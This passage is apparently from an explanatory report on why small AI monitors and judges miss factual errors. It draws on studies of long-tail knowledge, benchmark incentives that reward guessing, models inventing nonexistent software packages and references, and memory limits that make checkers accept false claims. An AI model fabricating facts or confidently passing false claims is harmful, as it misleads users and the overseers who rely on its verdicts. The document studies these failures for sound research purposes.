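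Larger models are better at rare facts, but size alone is an expensive remedy. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), researchers tested the BLOOM family of models on questions for which the training data held fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose so slowly with size that, if the trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. That is over 600,000 times as many as the largest open model in Li's test. (The estimate extends a line far beyond the data, and assumes that larger models would otherwise be trained like BLOOM.)

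*Predictable Confabulations* combines size and frequency in one formula. Its authors asked 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. An automated checker compared each reference with scholarly databases and scored its accuracy from 0 to 1. The scores fitted an S-shaped curve:

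quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Size and topic together accounted for 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and for 74% to 94% within single families.

The formula implies that a smaller model can match a larger one on a topic with more publications. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.22 to the quality score in three of the four families, and a tenfold increase in publications added about 0.08. By these figures, a model one-tenth the size needs a topic with roughly 560 times as many publications to do equally well. Gu and colleagues found a factor of only 14, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a larger literature consists mostly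 of new papers rather than repeated mentions of the same ones.

Frequency also affects whether a model can recall a fact it has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models had stored the least popular fifth of facts almost as often as the most popular fifth, a gap of about five points. The gap was much wider when they had to recall stored facts without thinking. So when the strongest models get a rare fact wrong, they have often stored it but failed to recall it. It would be risky to assume the same of a small monitor, which has less room to store facts.

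How well a model knows a fact depends on how often that fact appears in text, not how often its subject does. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about the years they were founded or opened. For obscure places and institutions, the models got 30% of names and 26% of years right. For prominent ones, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years.

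Models' accuracy on founding years also depends on the kind of institution. They scored about 20 points higher on journals than the journals' prominence would predict, perhaps because so many references pair a journal's name with a date. They scored 10 points lower than predicted on museums and 31 points lower on towns and other places, whose founding dates often appear only in the history section of an encyclopedia article. A monitor may therefore answer many other questions about a well-known museum correctly and still be unable to tell whether a report gives the right opening year.

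## What does a model do when it lacks a fact?

A language model that lacks a fact often makes one up, even when it is free to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. The model's missing knowledge explains these errors, but not why it answered instead of declining.

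### Why training favours guesses

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In that text, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so the model learns to give a date there, whether or not it has stored the right one.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this must go wrong. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So about 20% of further questions would concern people whose birthdays the model had never seen, and a guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365. Leaving out some small terms, this gives:

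error rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once

The bound holds for models of any size, even if the training text contains no errors. It assumes that the model's predictions match the text's overall frequencies, which this stage of training encourages. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be bad at predicting text. A small model's error rate is probably well above the bound, because the model also fails to store facts that appeared several times, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

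Developers try to correct these errors in later training, but the tests they use to compare models mostly reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing correctly. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess then earns on average:

p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns zero, guessing raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right, p, is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should guess if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, if it is more than 75% sure. Most tests have no penalty, so even a wild guess has a better expected score than declining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks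 and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

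Human feedback can have a similar effect, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Models also keep guessing when declining earns partial credit. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of 2025 that declining a question would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. The models declined more often as the reward rose, but each would still have scored higher by declining every question.

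### Answering and declining inside the model

Small models have some internal information about which questions they can't answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Half the questions were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text lacked a necessary detail.

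Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible first word a score. The researchers compared the best-scoring word that would begin an answer with the best-scoring one that would begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unclear":

margin = best answer score − best abstention score

A positive margin means the model is inclined to answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's actual behavior 97.6% of the time. By this measure, the models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions on average and declined about 30% of the answerable ones.

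| Model family | Parameters, billions | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 4 → 9 | 34% → 11% | 27% → 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 12 | 41% → 26% | 25% → 16% |
| Llama 3 | 3 → 8 | 32% → 21% | 39% → 45% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 → 14 | 24% → 36% | 29% → 9% |
| Phi-4 | 4 → 14 | 32% → 16% | 21% → 37% |

In every model family, the margin separated the two kinds of question better in the larger model, but only Gemma improved on both error rates. In the other four families, one rate fell and the other rose, so the larger model was also either more cautious or less cautious than the smaller one.

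Nguyen, Xu and colleagues then found that about 5% of each network's components produce the margin. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. Amplifying the declining components even a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

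The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a museum was founded. A model may have a weaker internal signal, or none, when the answer exists but the model didn't store it.

### A package that does not exist

Software packages are ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry. They make a good test of missing knowledge because researchers can check whether a name is in the registry. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 270 programming requests they had designed to be impossible to meet to 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

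Some requests were impossible in theory, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of any length. Others asked for a plausible package or feature that does not exist. A smaller group contained misspelled package names and other traps. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, most of which differed only slightly from an impossible request, for instance by naming a real package instead of a fictional one.

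In one of the 270 requests, a developer on a deadline wants to load a program's settings from a file using dotenv-vault-lite, but the JavaScript registry npm has no package by that name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an install command, sample code, a list of options, a version for the related language TypeScript, and a security tip about keeping the settings file out of version control. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake.

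The reply is convincing because most of it would apply to dotenv, a real package that does this job. Nothing in the request rules out a "lite" version, just as nothing in the museum's leaflet rules out the wrong founding year. A developer who ran the install command would get an error, or whatever code someone had since published under that name.

Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses, using a note on what was wrong with each request. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Across all models, 54% of responses to the 270 requests were fabrications and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest handled the problem another way, such as by correcting a misspelled name. On the solvable controls, the models wrongly refused once in 1,547 responses and fabricated something in 5%. Dasu and colleagues conclude that the models refused so few of the 270 requests because they did not recognise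 that the requests were impossible.

The fabrication rate fell with size, but by very different amounts:

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Of which npm and Rust packages | Misspellings and other traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

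This is likely because textbooks and papers often discuss famous impossibility results, and a model can sometimes work out that two requirements conflict. But hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist, so a model must know the real packages well enough to recognize that one isn't among them. A misspelling is easier to notice because the name closely resembles a real one that the model often knows. Models fabricated something for only 14% of misspelled package names, compared with 94% of fictional npm packages.

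The trend for plausible names could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The researchers also ran every model up to 32 billion parameters at 4 bits and the larger ones at full precision, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of rounding. Rounding to 4 bits removed much of the stored knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so the smaller models might have done better at full precision. Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. On theoretical impossibilities, gpt-oss-120b fabricated 26% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 30%. On plausible names, the rates were 80% and 79%.

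MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the main exception. It fabricated only 31% of the time on plausible names, after reasoning for much longer than most of the other models. But on 28 of its 361 prompts it used up its output budget without giving an answer, and it still made up descriptions for half of the npm and Rust packages. It described one of them as a library from Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check.

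Two-thirds of the fabrications carried no caveat. Another 19% included a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but the model still wrote the code. These shares are rough, because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. Fabrications with such a warning made up 29% of the total from the three models that fabricated least, but only 4% from the two oldest. So a small model's confident tone is weak evidence that it has the relevant knowledge.

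The wording of a request also mattered. Models fabricated in 64% of cases when the request was for internal documentation, but in 44% when it was a casual question. Dasu and colleagues used only one wording for each request, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

### Wrong subjects and wrong details

Models also make errors about things that do exist, and these errors change with model size. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) chose subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three specific facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. An automated checker first tested whether the response described the right subject, then whether it gave the three facts correctly. It counted an omitted fact as wrong.

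When models with 8 to 32 billion parameters attempted an answer, they described the wrong subject 55% of the time. For the larger proprietary models, the figure was 12%. Among responses about the right subject, the share of wrong facts fell less steeply, from about 52% to 27%. The larger models usually knew what they were writing about, but about 40% of their responses still contained exactly one wrong fact. (The checker agreed with people on 79% of subjects and 88% of facts.)

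This matters when a small model checks a larger one. The larger model's typical mistake is a single wrong detail in a mostly correct account, and the small model may not even recognise the subject.

A small model could avoid many errors by declining more often. OpenAI points out that a model that knows no Māori can easily tell that it can't answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some must judge how far to trust what it knows. In practice, similar models differ greatly in how often they decline. In the test by Robertson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of their responses. Llama declined to answer 31% of the time and described the wrong subject 30% of the time. Gemma declined only 2.5% of the time and described the wrong subject 59% of the time.

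*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found equally large differences with invented subjects. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered between 7% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 73% (Gemma 3 12B) of questions as if the subject were real. The most cautious models also declined more questions about real subjects.

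Larger models were not reliably better. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, Qwen 3 answered 33% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on seven of eight measures. The 70B model may have learned more about real subjects but also become more prone to answer.

Invented subjects are a fair substitute for obscure real ones when testing how often models decline to answer. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, Jung and Gonen found that the rate at which models declined questions about invented subjects had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for obscure real subjects, but only 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

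### From writing to checking

All these studies test models as writers, so they only suggest how a monitor might behave. A monitor judges a founding year or a package's options rather than producing them, and it can make different errors in doing so. How the operator words the task may also matter. The six models in Jung and Gonen's main test treated an invented subject as real 33% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16% when asked whether it existed. A monitor that receives a finished report is closer to the first situation unless the operator tells it to question whether the subjects exist, because the report presents them as real.

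Greater size helps most with well-known impossibilities and with recognising real subjects, less with exact details, and least with plausible names for things that don't exist. Whether a model admits that it doesn't know something depends heavily on its training, so an operator can't infer this from its parameter count.

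## Why does limited memory make a checker accept false claims?

A checker that roughly remembers the museum's founding year can often judge a date that someone else supplies, but some wrong years will also fit its memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much memory a checker needs to keep such mistakes rare. It also proves that, by a standard measure of error, a checker with limited memory does best if it gives some false claims the same high confidence as true ones.

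The village church in the earlier example dates from some year within a 500-year span. With nine bits, a checker can store the exact year and reject all others. With two bits, it can store only which quarter of the span contains the year, so it accepts every date in that quarter, including 124 of the 499 wrong ones (about 25%). Each additional bit halves the range of dates it accepts.

The checker could instead use the same memory to store exact years for two churches in nine and reject every date for the rest. It would then accept nothing false, but it would reject 78% of true dates. A shortage of memory therefore forces a choice between accepting some false dates and rejecting some true ones. Because there are so many possible false dates, rejecting true ones is the error that takes much less memory to avoid. If the claims gave the exact day, storing it would take about 17.5 bits instead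 of nine, but two bits would still reject three-quarters of the wrong dates.

### The Bloom filter

The simplest checker of this kind is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. Databases use it to avoid searching a disk for records that aren't there. The filter consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few hash functions, which are fixed rules that turn any text into a random-looking position in the row. To store a fact, a program sets the bits at that fact's positions to 1. To check a claim, the program looks up the claim's positions and accepts the claim if all those bits are 1.

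Suppose three hash functions give the fact "the Orlow Button Museum opened in 1926" positions 3, 7 and 12, and give another stored fact positions 5, 7 and 14. The false claim that the museum opened in 1931 might get positions 3, 5 and 12. Storing the two facts set all three of those bits to 1, so the filter accepts the claim, and there is no way to tell from the bits that the match is accidental. The filter never rejects a fact it has stored, because that fact's bits stay at 1.

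A program can also keep adding facts to a Bloom filter indefinitely, but as it does, more bits turn to 1 and the filter accepts more falsehoods. With about 9.6 bits per fact, a well-tuned filter accepts 1% of random falsehoods, and with half as many bits it accepts 10%. The length of the facts doesn't affect these figures, because the filter doesn't store the facts themselves.

### The minimum memory per fact

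Guo and Li ask how well a checker of any design could do. They imagine a set of facts scattered at random among a vastly larger number of plausible but false claims. The checker sees the facts in advance, stores some information about them, and later has to judge any claim from that information alone. They call an accepted falsehood a "false positive" or a hallucination, which in this report is a false acceptance.

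The memory a checker needs depends on how differently it treats facts and falsehoods. The measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible verdict, divide its probability on a fact by its probability on a falsehood and take the base-2 logarithm. Then average the results over the verdicts that facts receive:

D = Σ P(verdict | fact) × log₂ [P(verdict | fact) / P(verdict | falsehood)]

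A checker that treats facts and falsehoods alike has a D of zero. The theorem says that a checker needs at least D bits of memory per fact, where D is the smallest divergence that meets the required error rates, and that some design can come as close to this minimum as desired. For yes-or-no verdicts, with a false-acceptance rate q and a false-rejection rate r, it gives:

bits per fact ≥ (1 − r) log₂ [(1 − r) / q] + r log₂ [r / (1 − q)]

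If the checker never rejects a fact, r is zero and this becomes log₂(1/q).

A simple example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a designer builds checkers at random, each of which accepts any given claim with a probability of one in four. The chance that a checker accepts three particular facts is 1 in 64, so the designer would have to try about 64 checkers to find one that does. Recording which one it was would take six bits, or two per fact. That checker would still accept a quarter of all falsehoods, because the designer selected it only for its verdicts on the facts. Guo and Li use a more elaborate version of this search to show that the minimum is achievable. They show that no design can do better by using the fact that a checker's verdicts can't contain more information about the facts than its memory does.

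The table gives the lowest possible rate of false acceptance for several amounts of memory.

| Bits per fact | Rejecting no facts | Rejecting 10% of facts | Rejecting 50% of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.03% | Under 0.0001% |

An operator might instead fix the false-acceptance rate at 1%. If the checker may not reject any facts, this takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per fact, about two-thirds of what a Bloom filter uses. If it may reject 10% of them, it takes:

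0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits

Allowing a monitor to reject some true claims helps only modestly, and in practice false rejections are a serious drawback. Suppose a monitor with two bits per fact checks 1,000 claims about rare facts, of which 100 are false. If it rejects no true claims, it catches 75 of the false ones. If it rejects 10% of the true claims, it catches about 85, but it also raises 90 false alarms.

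A checker needs far more memory to accept no false claims at all. In the formula, the memory needed grows without limit as q approaches zero, unless the checker also rejects every fact. With a finite number of claims, the memory needed is finite but can still be large. To pick out 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers from all 10 trillion without error, a checker needs about 31 bits per number. With 10 bits per number, it would accept 0.1% of the wrong numbers, which is 10 billion of them.

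Guo and Li prove the result for the limit where the share of claims that are facts approaches zero, but it changes little when facts are merely uncommon. If one claim in 500 is true, the minimum memory for 1% false acceptance is about 6.5 bits per fact instead of 6.6.

### Why a stricter threshold doesn't remove them

Guo and Li show that, when log loss measures the errors, giving doubtful claims a middling score isn't the best use of a monitor's limited memory. Such scores could in principle let operators reject doubtful claims by setting the threshold for acceptance above them. Log loss, a standard penalty in training, is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, where x is a score between 0 and 1. A confident mistake therefore gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

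Since confident mistakes cost so much, one might expect the best checker to spread its scores for falsehoods over low and middling values. Instead, there is a single best arrangement, and it uses only two scores. Every fact gets the same high score. Most falsehoods get zero, but a share q of them get exactly the same score as the facts, where

q = 2^(−bits per fact)

With three bits per fact, q is one-eighth. If errors on facts and on falsehoods count equally, the shared score is 1 / (1 + q), or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.8 then accepts all the facts and an eighth of the falsehoods, while a threshold of 0.95 rejects everything. No threshold can separate the facts from that eighth of the falsehoods, because they all have the same score.

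The score of 0.89 is well calibrated, because in an equal mix of facts and falsehoods, eight out of nine claims with that score would be true. The checker has used all its memory to rule out the other falsehoods, so it can't rank the claims that remain. If errors on facts counted four times as much, the shared score would rise to 0.97, but with three bits per fact, an eighth of the falsehoods would still receive it.

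This two-score pattern applies only to the best possible checker under log loss, but the limit on yes-or-no verdicts holds for a threshold on any kind of score. That includes the final score of a multi-stage verification process, as long as the whole process relies on the same memory. Moving the threshold can trade false acceptances for false rejections, but it can't reduce both below the limit.

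### Tests on small networks and a 2-billion-parameter model

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, the kind of network that language models use. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the "facts" and trained networks with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters to tell the facts from all other strings. Each round of training used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings.

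The networks gave most non-facts scores near zero, but some got high scores that overlapped with those of the facts. The overlap was clearest where the facts clustered at a high score. When the training put little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out more than the theory predicts. The scores contained about 12% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the networks' error level, so the networks were close to optimal. They stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, as in the biography experiments.

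Putting more weight on facts in training made the networks accept more falsehoods. In one pair of runs, giving facts four times the weight reduced the information stored per fact from 1.8 bits to 1.6. The minimum information needed to achieve the networks' error rates fell from 1.6 bits to 1.3, which by the formula corresponds to a rise in false acceptance from about 33% to 40%. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasise rejecting falsehoods in training. The theory fitted less well when facts were common. When they made up 30% of all possible strings, the networks used 40% to 45% more information than the minimum.

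Guo and Li tested a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion parameters. They left those parameters fixed and trained a small add-on of about 100,000 or 200,000 more. The 10,000 facts were either random 13-digit numbers or ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) from the Open Library catalogue, depending on the run. The false ISBNs had real opening digits and a valid check digit, which is the last digit and is calculated from the other twelve, so the model couldn't reject them on form alone.

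Across 12 runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. Real ISBNs were no easier than random numbers. Pretraining helped the model learn the task faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact. At the average distance from the minimum, that corresponds to accepting roughly one false ISBN in eight. The add-on stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, about a tenth as much as the small networks.

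### How much memory a real monitor has for each fact

The models in these experiments were trained specifically as checkers, on labelled examples of facts and falsehoods. A monitor learns most of its facts as a by-product of predicting text, and the theorem doesn't determine how much memory this leaves for each fact.

A rough calculation shows why size could matter so much. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for only about one bit per Wikidata fact. If it accepted every fact, it would also accept at least half of all random falsehoods. A trillion-parameter model would have about 130 bits per fact, far more than it needs.

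Real models don't spread their memory so evenly. Gu and colleagues found that grammar and common facts take priority over rare facts. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li in which models were trained on 400,000 invented profiles, some much rarer than others. For people who appeared only four times in training, a model with 253 million parameters answered about 40% of questions correctly, and one with 7 million got almost all of them wrong. The models wrote grammatical profiles with false details instead of leaving gaps.

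If a checker stores nothing about a fact, the theorem implies only that it will treat true and false claims about that fact alike. Whether a monitor passes or flags those claims depends on its general leaning, which comes from its training and instructions.

Many monitors lean towards acceptance, but limited memory isn't the only reason. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The best judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The task depends mostly on understanding code, so missing facts probably don't explain this result.

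How a user presents a false claim can also affect whether a model objects to it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements from academic subjects. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a supposed student or professor mentioned it while asking for reading suggestions, and most of the models objected to the same statements less often. They also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend. Missing knowledge can't explain these differences, because each model's memory was the same each time.

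### Which claims the theorem fits

The theorem assumes that facts are random, so a checker can't work them out. Scholarly references come fairly close to this, because there are few real ones compared with the number of plausible combinations of author, title, journal and year. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes some of the false references as plausible inventions built from real parts. Of the responses from the five tested models released in 2026, 35% were fabrications and only 32% were correct in every field. The models rarely repeated fabrications already in circulation and usually produced new ones, as one would expect if the number of possible fabrications is almost unlimited.

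Tests with invented names also resemble the theorem's set-up. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, uses the term "false acceptance rate" for the share of nonexistent things that a model describes as if they were real. Jung and Gonen found a similar trade-off between invented and real subjects, but this result doesn't confirm the theorem, because models that differed only in caution would show the same pattern.

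Many other facts have structure, which lets a checker do more with the same memory. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate this for a related problem, in which a model recalls answers instead of judging them. They assume ten equally likely answers to each question and a memory of 160 bits. With 2,000 unrelated facts to store, even an ideal model gets 79% of the answers wrong, compared with 90% if it guessed. If 250 basic facts determine 2,500 answers, it gets 53% wrong. When they trained language models on invented facts, related facts also took longer to overload the memory than unrelated ones.

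Reasoning can also reduce the memory a checker needs. If Guo and Li had chosen the last digit of the false ISBNs at random, a model that could calculate check digits would have rejected nine out of ten of them without remembering any books. Achieving the same reduction from memory would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per ISBN. The theorem's limit therefore applies only to false claims that such checks can't detect. In the museum profile, it applies to the founding year but not to the wrong total.

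A claim's plausibility can also mislead a checker. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters a definition and four words to choose from. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well, the models chose it 28% to 41% of the time, against 25% for a random guess. The largest models were no better at avoiding it. With the right word back in place, the models picked it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had picked the substitute. So a good part of their success depended on the right word itself, but some of it may have come from working out which word fitted best. (The models had to choose one of the four, whereas a monitor can reject a claim outright.)

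The theorem also averages over random falsehoods, but a stronger model's errors aren't random. Experiments by Robertson and colleagues showed that they are often single wrong details in mostly correct accounts. A wrong year may also be close to the right one, which could make false acceptance much more common than the formula suggests. The checker that stores only a 125-year quarter for each church accepts 25% of all wrong years, but about 96% of years that are five years too late. A language model with a vague sense of a building's age probably has the same problem, whereas a Bloom filter avoids it by mapping neighbouring years to unrelated positions.

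The theorem also counts a true claim as false if it isn't among the facts the checker was supposed to learn. A deployed monitor will encounter true claims that were private or too recent to be in its training data. If it rejects everything it hasn't stored, it will flag these too, so its false-alarm rate can be higher than the formula gives.

Finally, the limit doesn't apply to a checker that can look things up, because it doesn't have to rely on its own memory. The automated checker in *Predictable Confabulations*, for example, searches scholarly databases. Four people rated 288 of the references it had checked, some of them twice, for a total of 301 ratings. The checker had accepted none of the references they considered fabricated. In all 17 cases where it disagreed with them, it had failed to confirm a real paper, and the reference contained at least one mistake, such as a wrong year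 or co-author.

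## Can a model grade answers it could not have given?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a small model can sometimes grade answers it could not have given. For example, finding two prime numbers whose product is 3,233 takes trial and error, but anyone given 53 and 61 can check them with one multiplication. On factual and technical questions, however, models grade much less accurately when they could not have answered the question themselves.

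### Why checking might be easier

Part of a judge's advantage is that a verdict has only two possible values, so a guess will often be right, while a guess at a founding year is almost always wrong. An earlier study found models worse at judging answers than at giving them. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw no such drop in the eleven models they tested, and suggest that using yes-or-no verdicts may be the reason.

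Recognising a fact can also take less memory than recalling it, if the checker is allowed to accept some false claims. And seeing the correct answer might help a model retrieve a fact it has stored but can't recall unprompted.

But most facts can't be checked the way the prime numbers can. Multiplying the primes confirms them, no matter who found them or how. The button museum's founding year can't be confirmed by calculation, so a model needs stored knowledge to check it, just as it does to answer.

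### Grading with and without a correct answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's own ability matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and corrected the benchmark's answers. Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people labelled each response, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses that had no clear verdict.

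Many of the finance questions require both a rule and a calculation. One asks how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a business's accounts for 2023. The payments are $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The international accounting standard for leases allows a simple treatment for low-value items, which spreads the total evenly over the two years. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is:

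(21,000 / 2) × (9 / 12) = $7,875

A judge that doesn't recall the exemption can check this arithmetic, but not whether it was the right calculation to do.

Five of the six models also served as judges. (The sixth, Gemma 2 2B, didn't keep to the required format.) They graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human expert's answer. Krumdick and colleagues measured how well the verdicts matched the human labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

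κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If half of the responses are correct, kappa equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A kappa of 0.46 then means a balanced accuracy of 73%, and a kappa of 0.16 means 58%.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
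|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did far worse on questions they had got wrong themselves, and Phi-4 was barely better than chance. Yi 1.5 34B did poorly whether or not it had answered the question correctly. With a human reference, every judge scored at least 0.56 on the questions it couldn't answer. The judges graded the same responses with and without the reference, so the responses can't have been too ambiguous to grade.

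A judge's own answer did not work well in place of a correct reference answer. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa was 0.13 when it used its own answer as the reference. In a variant where it had to choose between a right and a wrong response, using its own answer lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16.

The experiment can't separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of faulty reasoning, because the human references contained complete worked solutions, which made up for both. The margins of error are wide (±0.14 for GPT-4o's 0.16), and all the models date from 2024.

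Lin and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately. Their eleven judges ranged from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B and graded answers from three other models. The table gives averages over the judges on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could answer the question | 94% | 62% | 78% |
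| Judge could not answer it | 71% | 41% | 56% |

On questions they couldn't answer, the judges accepted 71% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones, so their verdicts were little help in telling the two apart. This is a balanced accuracy of 56%, close to what GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 would imply. Individual judges caught 46% to 75% of wrong answers on questions they could answer, and 30% to 51% on questions they couldn't.

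Lin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a judge's ability to answer a question is only weakly related to its ability to grade answers to it. They calculated the correlation between whether the judge could answer each question and whether its verdict was right, adjusting for whether the graded answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and data set, and it never reached 0.5.

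But two yes-or-no outcomes can have a low correlation even when the practical difference is large. Suppose a judge can answer half of the questions, and catches 62% of the wrong answers to those and 41% of the wrong answers to the rest. The correlation is only 0.21, because a judge's ability to answer a question does little to predict any single verdict. Even when these judges could answer a question, they missed 38% of the wrong answers to it.

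Several papers with other designs also suggest that models grade less reliably when they could not have done the task themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model chose between two versions of a response, one of which drew on a user's feedback. It preferred that version 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have improved the response unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it could not. In a small test in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a judge's reliability depended on whether it could solve the task itself, not on its price.

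*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) comes closest to the situation of a small monitor. Four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters relied on memory to grade answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their verdicts were right 72% to 78% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 60% to 66% of the time on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. When the judges graded a smaller model's PopQA answers, one was right only 44% of the time, which is worse than always giving whichever verdict was more often correct.

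### What an average hides

A single catch rate combines the questions a monitor can answer with those it can't. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors on the first kind and 30% on the second. If a share k of the errors falls on questions it can answer, it catches overall:

0.8k + 0.3(1 − k) = 0.3 + 0.5k

If errors are spread evenly, a monitor that knows 90% of the material catches 75% of them, and one that knows half catches 55%. An operator might therefore measure a 75% catch rate on a test of familiar topics, then get 55% on specialist reports. With the average rates from Lin and colleagues, 62% and 41%, the drop would be smaller, from 60% to 52%.

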